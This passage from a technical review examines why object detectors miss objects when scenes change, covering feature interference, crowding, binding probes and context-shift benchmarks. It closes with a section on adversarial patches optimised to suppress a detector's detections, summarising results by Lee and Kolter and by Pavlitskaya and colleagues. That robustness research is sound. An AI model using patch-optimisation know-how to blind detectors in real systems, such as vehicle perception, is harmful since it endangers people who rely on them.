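Such a chain does not easily extend across a room. Two boxes of this size have an IoU above 0.5 only if they are less than about 33 pixels apart, so it would take about ten steps to cover 300 pixels. If the detector applies NMS to each category separately, every box in the chain must also have the same label, which is possible on a full bookshelf but unlikely between an elephant and a distant cup. The chain also has no obvious starting point when the elephant covers none of the detected objects.

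Rosenfeld and colleagues only suggested this explanation. A simple check would be to record the boxes and scores before NMS runs. If the cup's score is unchanged at that point and the cup is missing only from the final list, NMS is responsible. If the score has already fallen, the cause is earlier in the network.

### Feature interference and the cat that became a zebra

Feature interference can happen in two ways. A detection box is a rectangle, so it nearly always contains some pixels that don't belong to the object. The box's features also depend on pixels outside it, because receptive fields extend beyond its edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues regard the effects of partial occlusion and learned associations as special cases of feature interference.

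They demonstrated this with YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, and a picture of a partly visible cat that the detector labelled a zebra. They left the cat's pixels unchanged and altered the rest of the picture in stages.

| Other pixels inside the box | Pixels outside the box | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Zebra |
| Original | Blank | Zebra |
| Blank | Blank | Cat |
| Blank | Random noise | Dog |

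The second and third rows differ only in the non-cat pixels inside the box, so those pixels caused the wrong label in the second row. The last two rows differ only outside the box, and the label changes there too. This is direct evidence that pixels outside an object's box can change the label the detector gives it.

However, the picture's real surroundings may have had nothing to do with the zebra label, since blanking them did not change it. Outside the box, only artificial noise changed the label, and only after the researchers had also blanked the background inside the box. They did not report the label for a cat with a blank background inside the box and its original surroundings outside. A "cat" label for that version would have suggested that the real surroundings were harmless, while any other label would have made the case for interference from outside the box much stronger.

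A single image can show that an effect exists, but not how common it is. Blanking out pixels also adds a dark shape with sharp edges, which could itself affect detection. The label alone doesn't show gradual changes in confidence. In the second row, the score for "zebra" may have dropped considerably but stayed above the score for "cat". A fuller test would use many images, fill the blanked area in several ways, and report the scores for every category.

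### Tracing a detection back to its pixels

Attribution methods automate this kind of test by estimating which parts of an image an output depends on. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, start from a blank image and put back small patches of the original. At each step, they choose the patch that does most to restore the original detection, measured by the IoU of the new and original boxes multiplied by the similarity of their category probabilities. Because the method judges each patch together with those already restored, it can find a piece of background that matters only in combination with the object.

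One test of the method used a detector with a known weakness. In 70% of its training images, a small square marker sat just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. The detector came to rely on both the object and the marker, and the method identified both. So a detector will use pixels outside the box if they help during training.

Yamauchi and colleagues also examined two errors by an ordinary detector. In one picture, it labelled a dog as a bird, and the method traced this to the sky around the dog. The detector seems to have learned to associate sky with birds, since they often appear against it. In the other, it misplaced the box around a bicycle, and the method traced this to a person's body. This shows that a neighbouring object can affect a box's position as well as its label.

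These are illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors happen. Attribution maps also depend on the method. For the same two errors, two older methods highlighted only the person's body or features, and a third produced a noisy map. The marker is the most convincing case because the researchers put the cause there themselves.

### The binding problem and cross-talk

Feature interference is related to the binding problem, an older question about how any visual system keeps track of which features belong together. Suppose a network has four units, which respond to "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". A red circle beside a blue square activates all four, but so does a blue circle beside a red square. Later layers that receive only these four signals can't tell the two pictures apart.

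Rosenfeld and colleagues trace the binding problem to work by Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron and described experiments on it in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg introduced the term "binding" to neuroscience in 1981. In 1982, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published a study of "illusory conjunctions", in which people combine features from different objects. For example, a person who sees a coloured circle and square very briefly may well swap their colours. Patients with Balint's syndrome, a neurological disorder, can still perceive features but have trouble binding them.

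Signals from different objects mix as they pass up through a network's layers, which Tsotsos calls "cross-talk". In max pooling, for example, if a cat produces 0.1 for "stripes" and a zebra beside it produces 0.9, a pooling cell that covers both keeps only the 0.9, so the result no longer shows which animal had the stripes. By the top of a network, Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine, "you have everything connected to everything". His own model, Selective Tuning, is meant to reduce cross-talk by sending a signal back down the network to weaken responses to the object's surroundings.

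A detector is less likely than the four-unit network to confuse which features belong to which object, because its feature maps preserve position: "red" on the left and "circle" on the left probably belong together. Features of different objects mix only to the extent that receptive fields, pooling or attention combine their positions, so how badly they mix is an empirical question.

### Crowding

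Crowding is an effect in human vision that resembles feature interference. A letter that is easy to read in the corner of the eye becomes unreadable when other letters are close to it, even though they don't cover it. Researchers have looked for the same effect in networks, using simple shapes on plain backgrounds. These experiments exclude most of the other explanations, because nothing is hidden, NMS plays no part, and there is no scene with familiar combinations of objects.

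Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small convolutional networks to recognize single handwritten even digits, then tested them with one or two other characters, called flankers, beside the digit. Accuracy fell as they added flankers or moved them closer to the digit. Odd digits lowered accuracy slightly more than handwritten characters from other alphabets, which suggests that similar objects interfere more. But printed letters in decorative fonts lowered it the most, though they look less like handwritten digits. About 40% of their pixels were white, compared with 20% for the other two groups, so they probably activated more filters. A flanker's effect may therefore depend more on how strongly it activates the network than on what kind of object it is.

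The networks were trained without flankers, so unfamiliarity is another possible explanation. Volokitin and colleagues tested this by training networks with two flankers, each 120 pixels from the digit. These networks did even better at that spacing than on isolated digits. But when the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below that on isolated digits, so the networks had learned to handle one arrangement rather than clutter in general.

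The images were also very coarse. For the standard network, the researchers shrank each image from 1,920 pixels wide to 60, which would have reduced a 120-pixel digit to less than four pixels. A single 5 by 5 filter in the first layer would then cover the digit and part of its neighbour, so some crowding was almost unavoidable.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019) objected in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* that such small networks might not behave like capable ones. They tested three larger networks, with up to 121 layers, on eight letters in images 224 pixels wide. They placed flankers 25 to 45 pixels from the target at ten angles. Each experiment had 70,400 test cases, which covered every combination of letters, sizes and black or white print. The networks recognized nearly all isolated letters in almost every experiment. Flankers reduced their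 accuracy, generally more when they were closer, but distance mattered much less than it does for people.

The networks lacked other features of human crowding. People find a black letter easier to read between white letters than between black ones, but colour had no clear effect on the networks. Some arrangements with distant flankers were harder for the networks than some with close ones, and pairs of flankers along one diagonal were especially harmful. The elephant's effects also changed unpredictably with its position.

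In *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*, Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2020) examined the layers of three networks already trained on photographs, AlexNet and two versions of ResNet50. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small "decoder" on each layer's features to read the direction of the shift in a vernier, a pair of vertical bars with one shifted slightly to the left or right. The vernier appeared beside other shapes in training and inside them in testing, which covered 72 arrangements with 6,400 trials each.

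A square around the vernier made the decoders less accurate, and adding more squares reduced accuracy further or left it about the same. But in people, adding a row of squares nearly removes the effect of the first one, presumably because the squares are grouped together and seen as separate from the vernier. *Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) compared 12 models of human crowding and found that those with a grouping component matched the data best.

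Doerig and colleagues covered one small area of the picture after another with noise to find out which ones mattered. Only areas near the vernier had much effect. This fits poorly with the elephant's influence across a whole room. The task might explain the difference, since judging a tiny shift between two bars requires mostly local information. The main maps also leave out effects below 40% of the largest one, so weak influences from further away would not appear. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that everything in a network interferes with everything else just because the connections exist.

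*Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence that mixing is the cause. A capsule network has groups of units, called capsules, that each represent one object or part, and it repeatedly adjusts which features go to which capsule. The networks did worse on the vernier when one shape surrounded it and recovered when more identical shapes were added, as people do. The researchers then used the capsules to reconstruct the picture. When performance was poor, the vernier and the shape were in the same capsule and degraded each other's reconstruction, whereas they were in separate capsules when performance recovered. The networks were tiny and the pictures were simple greyscale drawings, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

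### What does "entanglement" mean?

Rosenfeld and colleagues hope for signals that are "less entangled with surrounding features", but a failure to detect the cup does not by itself show that its features are entangled with the elephant's. The detector would give the same output whether the information about the cup was lost when the features mixed or was still usable but the last layers processed it incorrectly.

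One of the crowding results shows that misreading does happen. When diamonds surrounded the vernier, the decoders on ResNet50 did worse than chance, so the features must still have contained information about the shift, as Doerig, Bornet and colleagues point out. For example, if a decoder answers a left-or-right question correctly only 40% of the time, reversing all its answers would make it right 60% of the time.

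Researchers can examine features more directly with a probe, a small model trained to read one kind of information from a network's features while the network stays fixed. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for binding. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. For each pair of patches, the probe predicted whether they belonged to the same object by multiplying their features together in learned combinations, much as attention does.

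Using features from DINOv2-Large, a transformer trained without human labels, a probe correctly judged whether two image patches belonged to the same object 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". So the network represented fairly well which patches belonged together, although nobody had designed it to. Li and colleagues then scrambled this part of the features across the image and retrained a model to outline individual objects from the result. Its score fell from 35.1 to 28.2. They caution that this doesn't establish that binding, the grouping of patches into objects, causes good performance.

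The same network was worse at telling similar objects apart. In a test picture with several red cars, the middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped them as one kind of object. A detector that used only the last layer might therefore get less information for telling similar objects apart than one that also used the middle layers.

In a single-author preprint, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) argues that a probe could reach the 90% figure even if it often failed to link distant parts of an object, because most randomly chosen pairs of patches within one object are near neighbours. On COCO images, a probe on the newer DINOv3 gave nearby patches of the same object an average probability of 0.69 of belonging together, but only 0.44 when the patches were more than 15 apart. Singal fits the decline with an exponential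 curve that levels off at about 0.43. The part above that floor shrinks to about a third of its size every 5.5 patches.

Singal concedes that some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. A more telling result is that the probe confused two objects of the same category more often than two of different categories, by 12 to 13 percentage points. This gap stayed about the same when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances. A simpler test, based only on feature similarity, gave a gap of 5 to 6 points.

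If detectors inherit this weakness, a second chair should interfere with the detection of a chair more than an elephant does. An explanation based on unfamiliar combinations predicts the opposite, since chairs often appear together. Pasting a second chair or an elephant into the same images of rooms would help decide between the two explanations. Li and colleagues and Singal did not test this, because they studied general-purpose transformers on ordinary photographs, not detectors on altered ones. A probe also shows only what information is available, not whether a detector uses it.

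To find out why the cup is no longer detected, researchers could train a probe to recognize cups from the detector's own features and apply it to the picture with the elephant. If the probe still finds the cup, the detector is using its features incorrectly. Researchers could also take the cup's features from the original photograph, insert them at different layers while the detector processes the altered one, and see which layer restores the detection.

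Even if the cup's information is lost, the architecture is not necessarily the cause. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues concluded that it was in their crowding study, because a ResNet50 trained to rely on shape did no better than the ordinary one, but that was only one alternative form of training. Li and colleagues compared transformers of the same size and broadly the same design, and their probe's accuracy ranged from 90.2% for DINOv2 to 76.3% for MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches. Training alone can therefore greatly affect how well a network represents which patches belong together.

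## Do current detectors still depend on the surrounding scene?

Current detectors still miss objects when the scene around them changes. The most detailed evidence comes from *ContextShift*, a June 2026 preprint in which Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors on COCO photographs they had altered. In the main test, all five missed more objects when the photographs had new natural backgrounds. It is hard to say how many more, because the published percentages depend heavily on which backgrounds the researchers used and how they averaged the results.

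### How ContextShift alters a scene

The benchmark is built from all 4,952 photographs in COCO's validation set that contain a labelled object. In some tests, Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated, resized or moved one object within its scene and used an image-filling network to paint over the gap it left. In others, they replaced everything around the objects with a solid colour, a smooth gradient, blurry noise or a natural background.

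The natural backgrounds came from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers used only backgrounds without detectable objects, so that unlabelled objects would not distort the count.

The five detectors are Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 (a recent one-stage detector), and three successors to DETR (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). Only Faster R-CNN uses non-maximum suppression (NMS), so a chain reaction in NMS can't explain the other four detectors' errors. The researchers ignored detections with a confidence below 0.25 and required an IoU of at least 0.5 for a hit.

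Rotating an object raised the number of misses by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%. These figures are weak evidence of dependence on context, because a cow lying on its back looks odd against any background and a shrunken cup has less detail. Moving an object is a better test because its size and appearance stay the same, and this raised misses by only 16% on average. The preprint's summary table lists this change as a 16.4% fall, which lies outside the range printed beside it, from −0.2% to 40.7%. The five detectors' separate results in the appendix average +16.4%, so the minus sign must be an error.

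### Measuring how well an object fits a scene

To choose natural backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues needed a number for how well an object and a scene go together. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI = log₂[P(both) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log₂ P(both)

Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a dog (P(object) = 0.1), 10 show a park (P(scene) = 0.01), and five show both (P(both) = 0.005). If dogs and parks were unrelated, about one photograph would show both (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001), so they appear together five times as often as expected by chance. The top of the fraction is log₂ 5 = 2.32, the bottom is −log₂ 0.005 = 7.64, and NPMI is 2.32/7.64, or about 0.30.

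NPMI is 1 if the object and the scene only occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never occur together. In one sentence, Zlotnikov and colleagues describe P(both) as the share of a scene's own photographs that contain the object. In the example, that share would be 0.5 and give an impossible NPMI of about 9, so they presumably used the share of all photographs.

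These probabilities were estimated by running the text-prompted detector YOLO-World on about 1.8 million Places365 photographs. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. Repeating the calculation with each of the five tested detectors gave results that correlated with YOLO-World's at 0.68 to 0.78. The scale is therefore fairly stable, but it only measures how often an object and a scene occur together, not whether a composite picture looks realistic.

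### More missed objects and fewer false alarms

The main test used 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 categories, such as buses, cats and couches. Zlotnikov and colleagues placed each object on 30 natural backgrounds, ranging from very unlikely to very likely. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Total detections fell by 31% to 44%, and false alarms fell by 33% to 61%. They call this failure prediction suppression, because detections disappear without being replaced by wrong ones.

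False alarms fell partly because the new backgrounds contained nothing detectable, whereas an ordinary photograph contains many things that a detector may mistake for an object. Fewer false alarms also mean fewer detections in total, so the drop in total detections is weak evidence that detectors are losing real objects. The rise in misses is better evidence. In a variant of the test with differently chosen backgrounds, D-FINE's detections fell by 36.5% even though it missed 11% fewer objects.

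A percentage rise also looks large when the detector originally missed few objects. Going from 5 misses per 100 objects to 15 is a rise of 200%, but the detector still finds 85 of them. The results table for this test gives only relative changes, but these allow a rough estimate of the share of objects missed.

Take Faster R-CNN, which had the 227% rise. Let m be the share of objects it missed in the original photographs, and f its number of false alarms per photograph. With one labelled object in each, it made 1 − m + f detections per photograph. On the new backgrounds, misses rose by 227.1% and false alarms fell by 41.8%, so the number of detections became 1 − 3.271m + 0.582f. The total fell by 34.9%, which gives:

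1 − 3.271m + 0.582f = 0.651 × (1 − m + f)

This simplifies to 2.62m + 0.069f = 0.349. The number of false alarms hardly affects m, which is 13% if there were none and 11% if there was one per photograph. Faster R-CNN therefore missed roughly an eighth of the objects before the swap and 35% to 44% after it. These miss rates show a serious loss and are easier to interpret than "227%".

AP fell by only 11% for Faster R-CNN, and by 7% to 22% across the five detectors. AP also rises when a detector makes fewer false alarms, so it can hide a large rise in misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues are therefore right to report misses separately.

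The results depend heavily on the choice of backgrounds. The main averages give equal weight to equal stretches of the NPMI scale, even those containing few object-scene pairs. When the researchers grouped backgrounds by how often an object and a scene occur together, without correcting for how common each one is, misses rose by only 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR, and fell by 2% to 15% for the other three detectors. As a control, the researchers used a measure based on the spelling of the object's and scene's names, which amounts to choosing backgrounds arbitrarily. Misses then rose by 40% to 126%.

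The researchers describe suppression as robust to the choice of measure, but that holds for the total number of detections and not for misses. An arbitrary new background seems to make detectors miss more objects, but no single percentage from this preprint is a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

Crude pasting is a less likely explanation here than it was for the elephant. Zlotnikov and colleagues trimmed and softened each object's edges and adjusted its brightness to match the new background. The overall pattern also stayed the same across five levels of blending, from raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing.

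A plain background did less harm than a natural one. On a solid colour, misses rose by 13% on average, though YOLO26 missed 3% fewer objects than in the original photographs. In a larger test of natural backgrounds, with all 4,952 photographs and all 80 categories, misses rose by 24% to 72%, and each of the five detectors did worse than on a solid colour. The sets of objects differed slightly between the tests, but the results suggest that the wrong surroundings, or just cluttered ones, are worse for a detector than a plain background.

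### Does the box disappear or only its score?

A detector can miss an object because it gives the right box too low a score or because it produces no suitable box. Lowering the score threshold would recover the object only in the first case.

To find out which happens, Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.01 and checked whether any box overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. They call such a box a candidate. They then split the pairs of objects and natural backgrounds into five equal groups by NPMI.

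| NPMI of object and background | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in the candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible fifth, candidates disappeared for 22.5% of the objects that had them before, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable scene mainly stops detectors from forming a box.

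But the score column leaves out the objects that matter most, because it covers only objects with a candidate both before and after the swap. Suppose eight of ten objects keep a score of 0.8, while the other two drop from 0.4 to 0.005. Those two now count as having no candidate, so the share with a candidate falls from 100% to 80%, while the average score of the rest doesn't change. The result looks like missing boxes, although the detector drew the same boxes as before and only lowered two scores.

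This is plausible for the DETR family, since these detectors output a fixed number of boxes for every image and give most of them very low scores. The results do provide some evidence against a general loss of confidence. If scores had simply fallen, many objects would have ended up with intermediate scores, but most either kept a high score or dropped to zero. So lowering the threshold slightly won't recover many of the lost objects, whichever explanation is right.

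Other changes to the scene don't show the same gap. On blurry noise, the share of objects with a candidate box fell by 8.4% and the scores fell by 6.3%. On a solid colour, they fell by 2.8% and 3.0%. The evidence that scenes disrupt detection mainly by preventing boxes therefore comes from natural backgrounds and shrunken objects, and for shrunken objects, loss of detail is an obvious cause.

### Why do detectors do best in middling scenes?

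The table shows the smallest loss in the middle group, where objects and scenes occur together about as often as chance predicts or slightly less. One would have expected the smallest loss where objects are in their most typical scenes.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes. A boat on a harbour background may have the wrong size or lighting for that harbour, and the detector may tolerate this less than it would in a neutral scene. Another explanation is the selection of backgrounds. A harbour picture with no detectable boats, cars or people is unusual, so the "most compatible" backgrounds may not be very typical.

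The second explanation can't fully account for this pattern, which also appeared in unedited COCO photographs. The researchers used a classifier to name the scene in each photograph, calculated the NPMI for 36,335 labelled objects and again divided them into five equal groups. All five detectors had their highest AP in the middle group. In the least compatible group, AP was 23% to 35% lower and misses were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible group, AP was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% higher.

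Unedited photos have no cut edges or mismatched lighting, but the groups still differ in other ways. People appear in nearly every kind of scene, so their NPMI tends to be close to zero, and the middle group may contain a lot of them. If people are easier to detect than spoons, that alone could produce a peak in the middle. An object in an unlikely scene may also be small or half-hidden because nobody was trying to photograph it. Comparing only objects of the same class and similar size would remove much of this doubt.

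### Which detectors hold up best?

The table gives the rise in missed objects for each detector, in percent. The rows for rotated, shrunken and moved objects include only misses of the altered object.

| Change | Faster R-CNN | YOLO26 | Deformable DETR | RF-DETR | D-FINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotated | 147 | 87 | 62 | 84 | 87 |
| Object shrunk | 168 | 119 | 41 | 123 | 79 |
| Object moved | 41 | −0.2 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
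| Solid colour | 43 | −3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Blurry noise | 67 | 11 | 24 | 23 | 37 |
| Natural background, 1,079 photographs | 227 | 159 | 90 | 184 | 152 |
| Natural background, 4,952 photographs | 72 | 24 | 27 | 51 | 57 |

Faster R-CNN, the oldest design, has the largest rise in every row. YOLO26 has the smallest rise in four rows and Deformable DETR in the other three. The three transformers also differ a lot from one another, so attention over the whole image neither protects a detector from a changed scene nor makes it especially vulnerable.

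The detector with the smallest rise in missed objects may still miss more objects than another detector. By the calculation used above for Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR missed between 21% and 33% of objects before the swap to natural backgrounds and between 39% and 63% after it, with at most one false alarm per photograph. If the two detectors made similar numbers of false alarms, Deformable DETR missed more objects than Faster R-CNN, although its rise was less than half as large. It also kept only 81% of its AP, compared with 89% for Faster R-CNN and 93% for YOLO26, which kept the most.

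The five detectors also differ in size, training and backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so the comparison can't show that overall design caused any of the differences in their results. Zlotnikov and colleagues made YOLO26 miss fewer objects by retraining it on altered scenes, so training clearly plays some part.

An older benchmark covers many more detectors but changes the objects' appearance as well as the scene. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 images of COCO's object categories as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects, and in bad weather. They tested more than 100 detectors. A Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 mAP on COCO and 16.4 on the new images.

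Detectors that score higher on COCO also tend to score higher on COCO-O, so Mao and colleagues subtracted the expected score, 0.45 times the COCO score, from each detector's COCO-O score. They call the difference effective robustness. DETR scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, so its effective robustness was 17.1 − 0.45 × 42.0 = −1.8, compared with −0.4 for the Faster R-CNN. Giving Faster R-CNN a backbone that uses attention raised its effective robustness to +4.3. So attention seemed to help in the backbone but not in the later part of the detector that finds the objects. The researchers suspect that DETR's learned queries or its pairing algorithm depend too closely on the training data, but they call the question unsolved.

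The best detectors on COCO-O had been pre-trained on very large collections of images. Mao and colleagues point out that these detectors may have done well because they had already seen sketches and cartoons. The benchmark is also a poor measure of dependence on context, because a sketched cat looks different from a photographed one whatever surrounds it. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that their five detectors all lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their mAP on COCO-O, although their misses on natural backgrounds rose by 24% to 72%.

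### Detectors that search for whatever the user describes

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from far more varied images than those in COCO, so they might cope better with unusual scenes. In the tests with generated objects on roads, Mütze and colleagues found that an object's location mattered more than its kind. They also compared five text prompts and found that the wording mattered a great deal.

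With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 14% of 179 real objects lying on roads and 16% of some 3,500 generated ones. With "something on the street", it missed 44% of the real objects and 54% of the generated ones. YOLO-World, by contrast, missed 88% of the real objects with "object" but only 26% with "object on the street". These figures come from a low score threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, Grounding DINO also reported about ten false alarms per photograph with "object", though some were probably real things that nobody had labelled.

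The scene also affected how many objects were missed. Mütze and colleagues made four versions of their dataset, with different generated objects in the same places. The number of misses per scene had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 between versions, so a scene that was difficult with one set of objects was nearly always difficult with another. The correlation between the generated versions and scenes with real objects in those places was lower, at 0.44 to 0.61.

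The test with random positions suggests that an object's place in the scene causes the problem, but position could matter for several reasons. Every generated object in that test had a box of 100 by 130 pixels, so an object far down the road would have been much too large for its distance. A dark or cluttered patch of road could also make objects harder to see. The results therefore don't show how much of the problem comes from the surroundings.

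### Larger collections of out-of-place objects

Image generators have made it easy to produce out-of-place objects in large numbers. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO images with a generated object from a random category. Three large models that can interpret images gave the same classification of whether the new object fitted its scene for 73,929 of these images, and they classified the object as out of place in 88% of those.

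Before building the full collection, Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 images by hand and ran four detectors on them. Among objects that people judged to be successfully generated, YOLOv8 found 68%, a second COCO-trained detector 59%, the newer YOLOv11 51% and Grounding DINO 39%. These rates are low, but without matching figures for generated objects that fit their scenes, they don't show that context was the cause. Some of the objects were also badly drawn. The full collection can't show whether context was the cause either, because Yang and colleagues kept only images in which YOLOv8 had found the new object.

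In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) included the missing control by replacing an object with a generated one of the same kind. They also replaced it with different generated objects that suited the scene well, moderately or badly. They then marked the object's position and asked several vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to name it. The models were right about 80% of the time for both the original objects and generated objects of the same kind, so generation itself had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy was about 50% for different objects that suited the scene well and about 40% for the rest.

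When Merlo and colleagues covered the background with noise, the models became better at naming the objects that least suited the scene. This fits the finding that plain backgrounds do less harm than natural ones, but the study tested naming, not detection. Something besides the scene also matters, because performance fell from 80% to 50% even for objects that suited the scene well. The new objects may have been less common or harder to name.

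### Cars and the road beneath them

In driving scenes, detectors seem to rely on the road to find cars. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (*Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, 2024) trained a two-stage detector on city streets, then set its early features to zero wherever the image showed road. This disrupted vehicle detection much more than zeroing the features for sky, especially for small vehicles. In one simulated street scene, YOLOv8 found three of four vehicles in the original image but only one with the road masked.

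Son and colleagues argue that road pixels far outnumber car pixels and look much simpler, so a network learns to recognize the road first and then uses it as a clue. A simpler explanation for why the road might matter more than the sky is that cars touch it. A car's receptive field therefore contains a lot of road, and erasing the road leaves an artificial edge right under the wheels. A fairer comparison would erase an equally large area of something else that touches the car.

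The strength of the association also varied between datasets. Son and colleagues counted how many detections changed when they removed one type of background, and divided this by the number of real objects. In Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated driving dataset, the highest value for cars was only 0.03, when buildings were removed. A detector may therefore rely only slightly even on the type of background that affects it most.

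### Do changes to one object still affect the others?

*ContextShift* adds no new objects, but its results suggest that non-local effects may persist in current detectors. After altering an object, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted misses both for that object alone and for all labelled objects in the picture. They don't compare the two counts, but the comparison is informative when the altered object became easier to find.

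Enlarging an object made Faster R-CNN miss it 7.1% less often, but the detector's total misses in the same pictures rose by 2.7%, so it must have missed more of the other objects. YOLO26 and Deformable DETR show the same pattern, with total misses rising by 0.4% and 0.1%. When an object was moved, YOLO26 missed it about as often as before, but the detector's total misses rose by 2.5%.

The enlarged or moved object can't have hidden its neighbours, because the researchers excluded pictures in which it would have overlapped another labelled object. When an object was moved, however, the network that filled the gap it left may have altered part of a neighbour. This is less of a problem with enlarged objects, which cover the place where the original stood.

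Chance could explain these small rises, because the formula that Zlotnikov and colleagues use for error margins gives roughly 5 percentage points for about 1,400 pictures. Counting the unaltered objects separately would be a much better test and would need no new images.

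## Can a small patch hide objects far away from it, and can such patches be stopped?

A small patch can hide objects that it doesn't touch, at least if its maker has full access to the detector. Filters that find and remove patches stop many known ones, but some fail against attackers who account for them.

An adversarial patch, unlike a pasted elephant, comes from a search. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the detector's errors, changes every pixel in the direction that increases the errors, and repeats this many times. The final pattern is close to the most harmful one the program can find.

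The transplant experiment's figure of 4.5% of positions estimates how often an ordinary object disrupts detections that it doesn't touch. A successful patch shows how strong such an effect can get, but not how often it happens by accident.

### A patch that suppresses everything in view

Earlier patches generally had to cover the object they were meant to hide. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) instead optimised a single patch to remove all of YOLOv3's detections in any image, wherever the patch was. They compared it with DPatch, an earlier method. The table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU of 0.5, with two confidence thresholds.

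| Patch | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, valid colours | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's, valid colours | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Lee and Kolter's, impossible colours | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The near-zero scores in the last row come from a patch with pixel values outside the range an image can contain. Lee and Kolter included it only because DPatch had not limited its pixel values either. The third row is the meaningful result. The loss is still severe, but the detector kept about a quarter of its mAP at the lower threshold.

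The valid patches covered roughly 4% to 8% of the image and appeared in random places, so some of the loss came from patches that sometimes hid parts of objects, rather than from effects at a distance. Lee and Kolter describe the valid version of DPatch as only marginally more effective than a random image. If so, a random image would also have caused a loss of nearly 16 points, and the better search accounts for the remaining 26.

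Lee and Kolter plotted the confidence of the candidate boxes for a sample image before non-maximum suppression (NMS). Most of the confident candidates were already around the patch, so the patch did not work by triggering NMS.

They also printed the patch and held it in front of a webcam. It could make objects disappear without covering them, but it generally had less influence on objects further away. When the patch was at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and the most confident ones remained. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that influence in a convolutional network falls off with distance.

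### How much do size and position matter?

*Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) compares each patch with a plain white square of the same size in the same place, to separate the patch's influence from the effect of covering part of the image. The success rate is the average share of YOLOv3's detections that disappear when the patch replaces the square. If the detector reports ten objects with the white square and two with the patch, the rate for that image is 80%.

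Patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels, or about 2% of the image, never reached a 50% success rate. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the image, the rate exceeded 90%. This comparison used only eight images, so the exact size a patch needs to be is uncertain.

On COCO's 5,000 validation images, a patch optimised for the centre removed 95% of detections when placed exactly there. Moving it by even one pixel cut the rate to around 18%, possibly because of subsampling. When the researchers varied the position during optimisation, the resulting patch removed 73.5% of detections.

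The formula slightly overstates the effect of weak patches, because an image with extra detections counts as zero rather than negative. If a harmless patch changes the count from ten to nine in one image and from ten to eleven in another, the average success rate is 5%, although the total number of detections hasn't changed. Some of the 18% may be chance variation of this kind.

When Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed these patches, the patches hid no objects. A new version, optimised to withstand changes in size, angle and colour, reached 56.1%. A patch that works almost perfectly in an image file may therefore be much less effective when printed.

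An ordinary sticker seems to do far less. Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, placed stickers of random size at random positions in 128 COCO images. They call the stickers adversarial but don't describe optimising them. They report that a sticker that overlapped nothing left DETR's other detections unaffected. This is weak evidence because they give no score for the same images without stickers, but it fits the low figure for transplanted objects that covered nothing.

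### Why attention gives a patch another route

In a transformer such as DETR, a patch can influence distant objects more directly. Each position on the map is a "token", and it has an attention weight for every token, computed from match scores called logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the weights add up to 1.

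Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, and 999 of them have a logit of 0. The weight of the remaining token depends on its own logit:

- At 0, it gets 1/1,000 = 0.1%.
- At 5, it gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 999) = 148/1,147 = 13%.
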